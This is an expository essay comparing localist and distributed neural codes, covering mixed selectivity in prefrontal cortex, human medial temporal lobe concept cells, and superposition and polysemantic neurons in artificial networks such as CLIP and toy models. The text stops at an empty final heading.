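In a systematic task, similar inputs need similar outputs. Reading English aloud is mostly systematic. "Cat" and "cap" look and sound alike, so learning to read one aloud usually helps with the other, and a dense code with a lot of overlap is useful. Understanding words is unsystematic, because "cat" and "cap" have unrelated meanings and learning one can interfere with the other. Matching names to faces and remembering particular events are also unsystematic. A sparse code reduces this interference by reducing overlap.

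In their comment on Page, Plaut and McClelland admitted that this tendency of trained networks was "not particularly well documented". The simulations by Bowers and colleagues fit it in one respect, since repeating words is a very systematic task and both networks trained on lists had fairly dense codes. But only one of them had units for single letters, so how systematic a task is may help explain how many units are active but not how interpretable each one becomes.

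### Generalisation by overlap

Overlap also lets a network generalize to unfamiliar inputs. Suppose robins produce the pattern 111000 over six units, and the network has learned equal connections from the three active units to the output "has feathers". An unfamiliar bird that produces 110100 shares two of those three units, so "has feathers" receives two-thirds of its usual input before the network has learned anything about the new bird. A new localist unit would have no overlap with the robin unit, so its connection to "has feathers" would have to be learned from scratch.

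In Plaut and McClelland's account, the units that two things share represent what they have in common, and the remaining units represent how they differ. Experience can reduce the overlap as the distinction between them becomes more important, or increase it as the distinction becomes less important. They propose that this is how a brain recognises things it meets only once, such as a particular tulip or piece of toast.

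Localists reply that their models generalise too, because new words are made of familiar letters. Plaut and McClelland had already argued, in their comment on Page, that this generalising comes from the distributed patterns that feed into the localist units, and that Page did not explain how a brain would find those patterns. They grant that localist-style models describe laboratory learning well, but most such experiments last between an hour and about 20 hours, which is too short for the underlying dimensions to change much. Over months or years, children shift from grouping living things by appearance to grouping them by how they live and reproduce, and Plaut and McClelland doubt that a model with fixed dimensions could capture this change.

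### How many things a code can hold

With n units that are either on or off, a strictly local code can represent n items, while a distributed code has 2ⁿ possible patterns. Twenty units give 20 items with a local code and 1,048,576 patterns with a distributed one. Sparse codes keep much of this advantage. If exactly five of 100 units are active for each item, there are about 75 million patterns. Plaut and McClelland argue that a sparse distributed code should not be treated as localist, because it scales better than a local code and because the same learning principles produce both sparse and dense codes.

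These totals are upper limits, because many of the patterns are nearly identical and a little noise would turn one into another. Suppose no two items may share more than one of their five active units. Each item then uses ten pairs of units that no other item can use. A hundred units contain only 4,950 pairs, so the code can hold at most 495 items. That is nearly five times as many as a local code can hold, but far fewer than 75 million.

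The argument that the brain has too few cells for grandmother cells is weak for familiar things, since a human brain has more than enough cells to represent every face a person knows. The argument is stronger for combinations, such as every familiar object in every place and every task, because each added factor multiplies the number of cells needed.

### Mixed selectivity in prefrontal cortex

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and following rules, suggest that neurons there take part in many combinations. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell served only one task, monkeys would run out of cells after two or three tasks. Fusi and colleagues also report that many cells behave differently in different contexts, as if they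 belonged to different groups, a property they call mixed selectivity. A localist could explain why the same cells are active in many tasks, since a cell for one object would be useful in every task involving that object, but a cell with one fixed meaning should not behave differently in different contexts.

In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) investigated whether mixed selectivity has a use. They analysed recordings from monkeys that saw two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In others, they picked out the two objects in the right order. There were 12 possible sequences of the four objects used, and the two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

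Most of the information about the task did not depend on specialised cells. The researchers could still work out each aspect of the task from the population after they removed individual cells' selectivity for that aspect. This is possible because a cell can, for example, fire for object A in the first test and for object B in the second. Its average response to the two objects is the same, but anyone who knows which test is under way can tell from its firing which object the monkey saw.

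Mixed cells also make more work possible for the neurons that receive their signals. Take a simpler task in which a monkey must look left for A and right for B under one rule, and do the reverse under a second rule. Let x be 1 for A and 0 for B, and let y be 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. A readout neuron receives x and y from two specialised cells and should fire, meaning "left", when

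w₁x + w₂y > θ

where w₁ and w₂ are its weights and θ is its threshold. To signal "left" for A under the first rule, w₁ has to exceed θ. To signal "left" for B under the second rule, w₂ has to exceed θ. It must stay silent for B under the first rule, where the sum is 0, so θ cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, and the neuron wrongly fires for A under the second rule. No choice of weights works.

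With a third cell that fires only for A under the second rule, the readout neuron can respond correctly in all four situations, using weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5. The third cell helps because its response to the combination is not the sum of its responses to the object and the rule. A cell that only added the two would give the readout neuron no new information. There are 16 ways to sort four situations into "fire" and "stay silent", and a readout neuron can perform 14 of them with the two specialised cells and all 16 with the third cell added.

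In the monkeys' memory task, the 24 conditions could be sorted into two groups in about 16.8 million ways. A readout neuron can perform more of these sortings when the population response has higher dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the patterns for the conditions differ. Rigotti and colleagues found that this dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This is evidence that the brain relies on the mixed responses, though it does not prove that losing them caused the errors.

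The result counts against a code with one set of cells for objects and another for rules, but less strongly against a localist code for combinations. The third cell in the example is dedicated to one combination, and 24 cells, each dedicated to one condition, would also let a readout neuron sort the conditions in any way. The evidence against such a code is that the recorded cells responded to varied mixtures. A mixed code in prefrontal cortex is still compatible with grandmother cells in the regions used to recognise things by sight.

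### Interference, and what the approach rules out

Overlapping patterns help a network generalise, but they can also cause catastrophic interference, in which learning something new quickly changes the connections and wipes out what the network knew before. Bowers and colleagues credit David Marr, in 1971, with the idea that the hippocampus avoids this by using sparse codes that keep memories apart. Localists add that dedicated units would protect knowledge in the cortex as well.

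Plaut and McClelland accept the problem and use it to explain why the brain has two learning systems. In the theory, which McClelland and two colleagues proposed in 1995, the cortex learns slowly from mixed examples and so finds the structure they share, while the hippocampus quickly stores arbitrary new facts in a sparse code. Plaut and McClelland argue that if Page were right, the cortex could learn quickly without interference and a separate hippocampal system would be redundant. This is a good reason to prefer their theory as an explanation of the division of labour, but it doesn't show that the cortex has no localist units, because the brain might have two systems for some other reason.

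If sparse distributed codes generalise poorly, the cortex needs dense ones, but *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* reports that nobody has found a dense code anywhere in the brain. It cites a review which concluded that a small subset of the recorded neurons carries nearly all the information in the population. But the other neurons may carry the same information redundantly, so this finding does not establish that few neurons respond. The 40% figure from prefrontal cortex does not establish that the code there is dense, because it counts all the cells engaged by a whole task, and far fewer may be active for any one item.

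In 2009, Bowers described dense distributed coding as a core claim of PDP and said that the claim would be false if PDP networks turned out to learn sparse, coarse or local codes. Plaut and McClelland answer that PDP takes no position on how many units should be active or how similar the things that activate a given unit should be. They add that most of the researchers Bowers cited for the supposed core claim were localists themselves.

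This answer makes PDP harder to refute. If a trained network may develop any code, including a localist one, finding a localist code in a brain would not count against the approach. Its predictions about which tasks produce which codes can still be wrong. Bowers and colleagues tested one such prediction and found that networks holding several words at once generalised with localist letter units. Plaut and McClelland make a firmer claim about the brain itself, that its representations are "unlikely to be localist in nature". That claim would be wrong if the knowledge of each familiar thing depended on its own dedicated set of neurons.

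## Concept cells: sparse and invariant, but not one cell per concept

The closest known match to Lettvin's mother cells is a group of neurons in the human medial temporal lobe (MTL), which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Some of these neurons respond to one particular person, whether the patient sees a photograph or drawing of that person or reads or hears the person's name. Neuroscientists call them concept cells. The researchers who discovered them deny that they are grandmother cells, and another research group suspects that many of them respond to how things look.

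### Recording from single neurons in people

These recordings come from people with epilepsy that drugs do not control, because experimenters cannot put electrodes into a healthy person's brain for research. When other tests fail to show where the seizures start, surgeons implant thin electrodes deep in the brain and leave them there for a week or more. They choose the sites on medical grounds alone, and the MTL is a common target.

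The best-known study, *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), used electrodes that each ended in nine microwires, eight for recording and one as a reference. A microwire picks up pulses from several nearby neurons, and software sorts the pulses by shape. A group of pulses that seems to come from one neuron counts as a single unit, and a group that probably mixes several neurons counts as a multi-unit. A multi-unit that responds to two people may therefore be two neurons that each respond to one of them.

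Eight patients completed 21 sessions of about half an hour, which yielded 993 units, 343 of them single units. It was hard to find a picture that would make any of these units fire, so the researchers first held a screening session, usually in the morning. Each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers had picked after interviewing the patient. The researchers quickly analysed the recordings, then tested the patient again with three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it contained a human face.

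A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of pulses between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the baseline average by more than five standard deviations. By this criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture. On average, each of them responded to only 2.8% of the pictures in the test.

### Seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston

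A neuron that responds to one photograph of an actress might be responding to her hair or the background. The researchers therefore tested invariance by comparing a unit's responses to all the pictures of a person with its responses to all the other pictures. They started with a high response threshold and lowered it step by step, recording the share of the person's pictures above it (hits) and the share of other pictures above it (false alarms). The area under the curve of hits against false alarms is the probability that a random picture of the person evokes a stronger response than a random other picture, with ties counting as half. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

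The researchers repeated the calculation with 99 random sets of pictures, each the same size as the real set, and called a unit invariant only if its area was larger for the real set than for all 99 random ones. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed. Thirty-eight of these preferred a person, six a landmark, five an animal and two a food. The median area was 0.94 and the lowest was 0.76. A unit with the lowest area responds more strongly to a picture of something else than to one of its preferred subject about one time in four, so the preferences of "invariant" units range from fairly loose to perfect.

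The Jennifer Aniston cell, a single unit in the left hippocampus, was one of those that discriminated perfectly. The patient saw 87 pictures, and the cell responded to all seven photographs of Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80. It fired about once every 35 seconds before a picture appeared, but a photograph of Aniston produced nearly five spikes on average within a third of a second. It did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it signals her presence.

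A hippocampal cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. It also responded to her written name. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both pictures and the written name of a person or object, though the researchers tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, not all of them.

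In a third case, a multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple. The patient thought the temple was the opera house. This belief and the buildings' resemblance could explain the response to the temple equally well, since the two must look quite alike for someone to confuse them.

Later recordings showed that the invariance extends to other senses. Roy quotes a report by Quian Quiroga and colleagues of a hippocampal neuron that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It fired less strongly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, found neurons that respond to both a smell and a picture with the same meaning. Few neurons combine the senses in this way for any one thing that experimenters have tried.

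### Why the discoverers reject grandmother cells

Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried argue in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008) that each concept activates a small proportion of MTL neurons, and that each of these neurons also responds to other concepts. By the 1986 definitions this is a distributed code, although a very sparse one.

The 2005 study had already given reasons for this view. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. But only two of the eight were single units, so some of the others may have mixed the signals of neighbouring neurons. The researchers also pointed out that half an hour is enough to test only a tiny part of what a person knows. Their success in finding an effective picture in so short a time suggests that each cell has many effective pictures, and later work turned this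 inference into a statistical estimate.

The screening sessions, held before the tests for invariance, also suggest that the typical responsive unit responded to more than one thing. Responsive units responded to 3.1% of about 94 pictures, or roughly three each. Most of the pictures probably showed different things, since the sessions were meant to cover as many things as possible.

In *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) found that when a neuron responded to more than one concept, the concepts were typically related. They measured how closely patients associated the people and places in the pictures, using the patients' own ratings and a score from the web. In Plaut and McClelland's terms, the neurons have low perplexity, but the concepts are related by association and need not resemble each other.

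Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, explain this by the role of the hippocampus in episodic memory, the memory of particular events. On their account, the group of neurons that responds to a friend is a pointer. Its activity can bring back details of the friend's face and voice, which are stored in the neocortex (the outer layer of the brain) and not in the group itself. When someone meets the friend in a café, some neurons in the friend's group begin to respond to the café as well. The groups for the friend and the café now overlap, and this overlap encodes the association between them.

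This kind of link can connect any two things. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that knowledge in the neocortex is instead organized by category, so that apples and bananas are both fruit and fruit is a kind of food. To show that concept cells work differently, they describe a neuron that responded to the actor Mr. T, in various photographs and by name, and also to Dolph Lundgren, but not to Sylvester Stallone. All three acted in *Rocky* films. If the cell had represented the characters of *Rocky*, it should have responded to Stallone, who played Rocky. They conclude that it reflects an association the patient had formed through experience.

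The example is good evidence against resemblance, since Lundgren looks more like Stallone than like Mr. T. It is weaker evidence against a category, because Mr. T and Lundgren both played Rocky's opponents, and a cell for that category should not respond to Rocky. The Aniston cell raises a similar doubt, because it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to other members of the cast, and both women are blonde. Arruda and Quian Quiroga are also unsure why one neuron responded to both aeroplanes and Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*. The patient may have remembered watching the film or may simply have known that Nielsen was in it.

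Overlap makes a neuron's firing harder to interpret. Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, recorded neurons that responded to several items, most of them associated, and found that the majority fired the same way to each. If such a neuron responds to both Aniston and Kudrow, its firing alone cannot show which of them the patient is looking at. The rest of the brain would have to compare its firing with that of neurons that respond to only one of the two. These neurons therefore fail the localists' test of interpretation, unless the pair counts as a single thing.

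### Learning a new pair

If overlap stores associations, it should appear as soon as someone learns a new association. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, tested this with 14 patients. After a screening session, they chose pairs of pictures, one of a person or animal and one of a landmark, so that at least one neuron responded to only one of the two. They then made composite images in which the person seemed to stand in front of the landmark. The patients saw the composites, then the separate pictures again, and had to match each person to the right landmark.

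One hippocampal neuron fired about 13 times a second when the patient saw a picture of a family member, but 3.6 times a second for the Eiffel Tower, about the same as before any picture appeared. The patient learned the pair after seeing a composite picture of the relative at the tower once, and the neuron's rate for the tower alone then rose to 7.6. Its average rate for other landmarks fell slightly, so the increase was specific to the tower.

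Of 613 units, 51 responded to a picture before learning, and 21 of these began to respond selectively to the picture paired with it, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Fourteen of the 21 had first responded to the person and added the place, while seven did the reverse. Of the 562 units that had responded to nothing at first, 12 responded to something afterwards, fewer than the 28 expected by chance. Learning therefore widened the responses of cells that were already active for one member of a pair and did not noticeably recruit new cells.

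The tower may instead remind the patient of the relative, and the neuron may respond to that thought. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that in about half of the cases the neuron responded to the new partner as quickly as to the original picture, which leaves no time for one to remind the patient of the other. The responses in the remaining cases could still result from reminders. The experiment lasted only half an hour, so it does not show how long the new responses last, though the related pairs that De Falco and colleagues found suggest that some associations persist.

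### Names, recall and sleep

*Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of cells that respond to names. Its 17 patients first saw 100 to 150 pictures in a screening session. The researchers chose up to twelve that made neurons fire and used them in a simple illustrated story. In the evening, they showed these pictures again with their written names before the patient learned the story. They then followed the same neurons through the night.

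Of 1,415 units, 339 responded to at least one picture. The researchers removed 25 that responded to more than one, leaving 314 "selective" units. Of these, 86 (27%) also responded to the written name of what their picture showed, and the researchers counted only these as concept cells. They made up 43% of the selective units in the amygdala and 32% in the hippocampus, but only 12% in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area that responds mainly to places.

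This working definition is stricter than the 2005 test because a cell that responds to seven photographs of Aniston doesn't count as a concept cell unless it also responds to her name. It is looser because one picture and the name are enough, with no need for a response to different pictures. The "exactly one picture" result follows from the method, since the researchers had excluded every unit that responded to two. The count therefore shows that many selective cells respond to more than a picture's appearance, but it cannot show how many concepts each cell responds to.

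The rest of the study supports the idea that these cells take part in memory. When patients retold the story, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their picture came back on the screen, when there was nothing relevant to see. During slow-wave sleep after learning, cells for different parts of the story became active together, especially during ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus. The cells did not fire in the order of the story's events. If they are pointers, they seem to record which things belonged to an episode, and something else must record the order of events.

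Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, found a similar link during learning. Concept cells, and a separate set of parahippocampal neurons that respond to locations, fired more on trials in which the patient memorised where an item was. Both results are correlations, so they don't show whether the patients would have forgotten anything if these neurons had been silent.

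According to Arruda and Quian Quiroga, concept cells also respond similarly across contexts. They cite a study that tested whether MTL neurons distinguish between overlapping memories, such as two events involving the same person, and found no evidence that they do. Neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex, by contrast, show mixed selectivity.

### Word meanings in the prefrontal cortex

Human prefrontal neurons that respond to meaning depend on context too. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded from the left prefrontal cortex, a different region from the one with concept cells. The 13 participants listened to sentences while awake during brain surgery. The researchers sorted the words into nine groups by meaning, such as food, animals, actions and names, using a computer model of which words occur in similar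 contexts.

Of 287 units, 48 responded selectively to one or more of the groups. Among the 19 selective units in the first set of recordings, 16 responded to only one group. Their responses reflected meaning more than sound, since they differed more between "sun" and "son" than between words that sound different but mean similar things. When participants heard the same words in random order, the units' average selectivity fell from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means a unit responds to only one group.

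These neurons are much less specific than the Berry cell. As far as this analysis shows, a unit that responds to food words is equally active for "salad" and "cake", so identifying the word would require a pattern of activity across many units. The study is evidence that single neurons outside the MTL can respond to meaning, but it does not support the idea of a neuron for each word.

### Regions of a visual space

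The discoverers of concept cells assume that areas outside the MTL handle visual detail. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) contrast the graded responses of visual cortex with the selective responses of the MTL in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*. Rey and colleagues also argue that MTL neurons mostly don't represent sensory features. Runnan Cao, Shuo Wang and their colleagues disagree. They think that many of these neurons respond to any image that falls within a certain region of a space of visual features. On their account, a neuron seems to prefer a concept because pictures of the same thing tend to fall close together in that space.

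In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) tested this on everyday objects. Fifteen patients saw 500 labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, ten from each of 50 categories. The researchers passed the same photographs through an artificial neural network trained to recognise objects, and used the activations of a late layer to describe each picture. They compressed these descriptions into a two-dimensional map on which similar pictures lie close together, and marked each neuron's firing rate at each picture's place on the map. They then smoothed the result and compared it with 1,000 versions made from shuffled responses, to look for regions where the neuron fired more than expected by chance.

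Of the 874 neurons that fired often enough to analyse, 89 had such a region. The average region contained about 22 pictures from five categories. One photograph labelled "apple" showed apples in an indoor scene, so it lay among the chairs on the map. A neuron selective for chairs also responded to this photograph, so its response matched the picture's appearance rather than its label.

Only 3.2% of the human neurons had an axis code like that of the monkey face cells, fewer than expected by chance. The regions are closer to what localists expect of a great-aunt cell, except that they often include several categories.

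The researchers also counted how many categories each neuron preferred. They included a neuron only if its response differed significantly between categories, and a preferred category had to raise the response at least 1.5 standard deviations above baseline. Thirty-nine neurons preferred one category and 82 preferred several, about five on average. For 45 of the 82, the preferred categories were close together on the map, while the other 37 had separate peaks. The region-based account explains the 39 single-category neurons by narrow regions and the 45 by wide ones. It describes the 37 with separate peaks but doesn't explain why one neuron should have several.

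A follow-up, *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), built the map from recordings of the patients' own visual cortex. MTL neurons responded to regions of this map too. But objects on it clustered by high-level category, and the researchers now write of "perceptual and conceptual" similarity, which narrows the disagreement between the two sides. Cats and dogs look alike and are also related in meaning, so a neuron that responds to both could be tracking either kind of similarity, and ordinary photographs of objects seldom separate the two.

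Another recent study, *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025), questions how sparse the hippocampal code is. It used a statistical model to decode which of five categories patients were viewing or remembering from the activity of 721 neurons. A large share of the neurons contributed, which the study takes as evidence of a distributed code. Page's objection to the monkey face-cell evidence applies here too. The five categories are also far broader than the concepts that concept cells respond to.

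### Single trials, weak thresholds and late responses

Arruda and Quian Quiroga have criticised the region-based account as it appeared in an earlier study of faces by the same group, not in the study with ImageNet pictures. *A human single-neuron dataset for face perception* summarises the earlier result as showing that neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to faces that look alike, which might explain how responses to individuals arise. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that each picture appeared only once and that a response needed to be only two standard deviations above baseline, so many responses could be false positives. They also describe the regions as convoluted, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. They add that faces that lie close together may belong to people whom the patient associates for reasons other than appearance, and that the neurons that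 preferred a single person responded after 438 milliseconds, long after the brain has recognised what it sees.

The complaint about thresholds has some force against the object study. The study found 121 neurons with a preference out of 874, but a test at the 5% level would pick out about 44 even if none had any preference. The second requirement removes some of these, but its threshold of 1.5 standard deviations is low, because about 7% of values in a normal distribution are at least that far above the average. With 50 categories, a neuron could pass the threshold for about three of them through noise alone, if its responses vary by chance as much as the baseline does. The complaint about single presentations is weaker here, because each category had ten photographs.

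The object study may also have missed the most selective cells, because it left out neurons that fired less than 0.15 times a second overall. Suppose a patient saw 500 pictures, one every 1.6 seconds, and a cell as quiet as the Aniston cell fired five times to each of the ten pictures in its preferred category. The cell would fire about 73 times in 800 seconds, or 0.09 times a second, and the researchers would have excluded it. Excluding such cells will make MTL neurons look less selective than they are.

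The late responses are harder to interpret. In the 2026 study, electrical activity in the hippocampus and amygdala began about 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, so visual signals reach the region long before 438 milliseconds. Arruda and Quian Quiroga are probably right that neurons that respond so late have little to do with recognising the face. But the concept cells reported in 2005 also responded late, at around 300 milliseconds, and a neuron involved in memory could still respond to how things look.

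### An experiment to separate the accounts

The two accounts make different predictions when looks and associations point in different directions. Suppose that a neuron responds to photographs of one familiar person:

| What the patient sees | If the neuron follows concepts and associations | If the neuron follows a visual region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger who looks very like the person | Little or no response | A strong response |
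| A close associate who looks quite different | Often a response | No response |
| The person's written name | A response | No response, or an equal response to other names |
| A landmark, after the patient learns to pair it with the person | A new response | No change |

Existing studies have tested parts of this table. A fixed visual region can't easily explain the neuron that responded to a relative and later also to the Eiffel Tower, or the 86 units that responded to written names. These results show that a purely visual account cannot be true of all MTL neurons. But 228 of the selective units in the sleep study did not respond to the name, and some may well have visual regions of the kind that Cao and colleagues describe. Nobody has mapped a neuron's visual region and then tested the same neuron with all four kinds of item.

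Time is the main obstacle. Showing 500 pictures six times each, at one every 1.6 seconds, would take about 80 minutes, and the sessions in 2005 lasted 30. A shorter version could use strangers' faces, because a patient has no associations with people they have never seen. The researchers would first find a neuron that responds to one of these faces and check whether it also responds to similar ones. They would then teach the patient that this stranger is married to another stranger who looks completely different. If the response spreads to the spouse but not to the lookalikes, it is following the association. Such a neuron would be hard to find, since concept cells tend to respond to familiar things.

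### Neurons with several separate peaks

The 37 neurons with separate peaks somewhat resemble the polysemantic neurons of language models. Each preferred categories that were far apart on the map and did not respond to much of what lay between them. Cao and colleagues considered whether each might be a mixture of several neurons with one preferred category apiece. They found that neurons with several preferred categories were separated from background signals about as well as those with one, so mixing is unlikely to be a general explanation.

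Two other explanations need to be ruled out before calling these neurons polysemantic. First, the threshold was low, so some of the responses may be false positives, which would be scattered over the map and look like separate peaks. Second, the patients may have associated categories that look different. The neuron that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen would have two distant peaks on a visual map, although the film Airplane! connects them. Cao and colleagues measured how similar the categories looked, which may not capture such associations. De Falco and colleagues asked their patients to rate associations. Collecting the same ratings for the 50 ImageNet categories, with repeated presentations and a stricter threshold, would show how many of the 37 neurons respond to unrelated things.

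## Why artificial neurons respond to unrelated things: the superposition hypothesis

Some neurons in artificial networks respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so many of its neurons must each help represent several features. Researchers can test this idea more thoroughly than any idea about the hippocampus, because they can show a network as many pictures as they like and examine all its connections.

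### Spider-Man, San Francisco, cats and cars

The closest artificial counterparts of concept cells come from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in CLIP's vision network that responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings of him, pictures of the word "spider" and images of real spiders. The paper compares this neuron to the Halle Berry cell.

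Goh and colleagues found a neuron for Donald Trump in every version of CLIP they examined. They labelled about 650 pictures by hand, and more than 90% of those that drove the neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. A localist could set a high threshold and call this a Trump unit. Goh and colleagues decided against the name "grandmother neuron" because of the weaker responses to associated people and things. They think of these neurons as topic detectors.

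CLIP recognises far more people than it has person neurons. It represents most of them with combinations of neurons. For example, the Trump neuron helps to represent Pence. CLIP is therefore not localist for people by Page's definition, which requires a unit for every familiar item. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI could not find a San Francisco neuron or a simple combination of neurons, such as those for "California" and "city", that represents it. OpenAI suspected that the information is encoded as a direction in activation space or in some more complex pattern.

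Goh and colleagues also classified 50 neurons sampled from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision network. They interpreted 76% as responding to one thing and 18% as polysemantic. They could not interpret the other 6%.

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has a neuron that responds to both cat heads and cars. Goh and colleagues concluded that it responds to two separate things, rather than to a shape they might share, such as cat eyes that look like headlights. To test this, researchers adjusted images step by step until they activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Some of these images showed a coherent cat's head with whiskers, while others showed the chrome and corners of a car. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, the neuron also responds to cat legs.

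### A network that has to compress its input

To find out why training would produce such neurons, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks so small that they knew every feature in advance. The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of hidden units, m, and then tries to restore it:

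h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The table of weights W has one column for each feature, and the column wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the space of hidden units. The hidden activity h is the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each direction. The network then adds a constant b to each result, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

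In the training data, each feature has a strength of zero with probability S and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. Sparseness here means that each feature is active in only a small fraction of inputs. Training reduces the total squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

One set of networks had 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. When every feature was always active, the networks stored the five most important ones in directions at right angles to each other and did not store the rest. When features were active less often, the networks stored more than five, in directions no longer at right angles. The less important features began to share dimensions first. Networks without the ReLU never stored more than five features, however rarely the features were active.

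### Three features in two dimensions

The simplest symmetrical case has three features and two hidden units. The three directions lie 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the hidden activity is (1, 0). Measuring this along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, an error that occurs because the directions are not at right angles. The ReLU replaces them with zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0), which matches the input.

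If features 1 and 2 are both active, the hidden activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the readout is 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right two features active but at half strength. If all three features are active, their directions cancel out, the hidden activity is (0, 0), and the output is the same as when no features are active.

Another kind of failure can occur when two active features have unequal strengths. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the readout for feature 2 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The ReLU sets this to zero, so feature 2 is lost even though it was present.

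Both hidden units are polysemantic, as the activation that each feature produces on its own makes clear. The last two columns give the same activations after turning the three directions by 45 degrees:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, turned | Unit 2, turned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.26 | −0.97 |

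In the original position, unit 1 changes its activation for all three features and unit 2 for two of them. But a researcher who recorded only positive activations would think that unit 1 was dedicated to feature 1, that unit 2 was dedicated to feature 2, and that feature 3 had no representation. After the turn, each unit is positively active for two features, but the outputs stay the same because the angles between the directions haven't changed. The units are just one of many possible sets of axes for this network, so the number of features a unit seems to respond to depends partly on the triangle's arbitrary orientation.

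### Why rare features can share a unit

A network with two features and one hidden unit is enough to show when sharing a unit reduces error. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, and its strength when active is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the network uses the unit only for feature 1 and ignores feature 2, the average squared error is p/3, because the average square of the strength is 1/3.

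The network could instead give the features opposite directions, +1 and −1. When only one is active, the ReLU recovers it perfectly. When both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the strength of the weaker feature. The total squared error averages 1/3 on these inputs, but they occur with probability p², so the average over all inputs is only p²/3.

If each feature is active a tenth of the time, sharing produces a tenth as much error as ignoring feature 2, and if each is active a hundredth of the time, it produces a hundredth as much. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because a network that ignores feature 2 can output the feature's average strength instead of zero. Doing so reduces its error to p/3 − p²/4, where p is the fraction of the time each feature is active, so sharing produces less error only when p is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks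 at each of many settings of frequency and importance, and found that the best arrangement changes abruptly between ignoring the feature and sharing.

With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the feature directions formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's share of the space by dividing its squared length by the total overlap of all features with its direction. For a triangle, this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), so each feature has two-thirds of a dimension. They suspect the regular shapes are partly a peculiarity of the toy model, but think superposition itself is likely to occur in real networks.

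They also trained versions that apply a ReLU to the hidden units, as a language model does to its MLP neurons. The individual units then matter because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Frequently active features got their own units, while rarer features shared units. Some networks had both dedicated and polysemantic units.

A network that computed the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden units had many units with one large weight and several small ones. Such a unit's strongest activations nearly all come from one feature, and its weaker ones come from several. The Trump neuron also responds most strongly to one thing and more weakly to others, but those others are mostly associated with Trump, whereas the toy network's features had no associations with one another.

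### Four codes for coloured shapes

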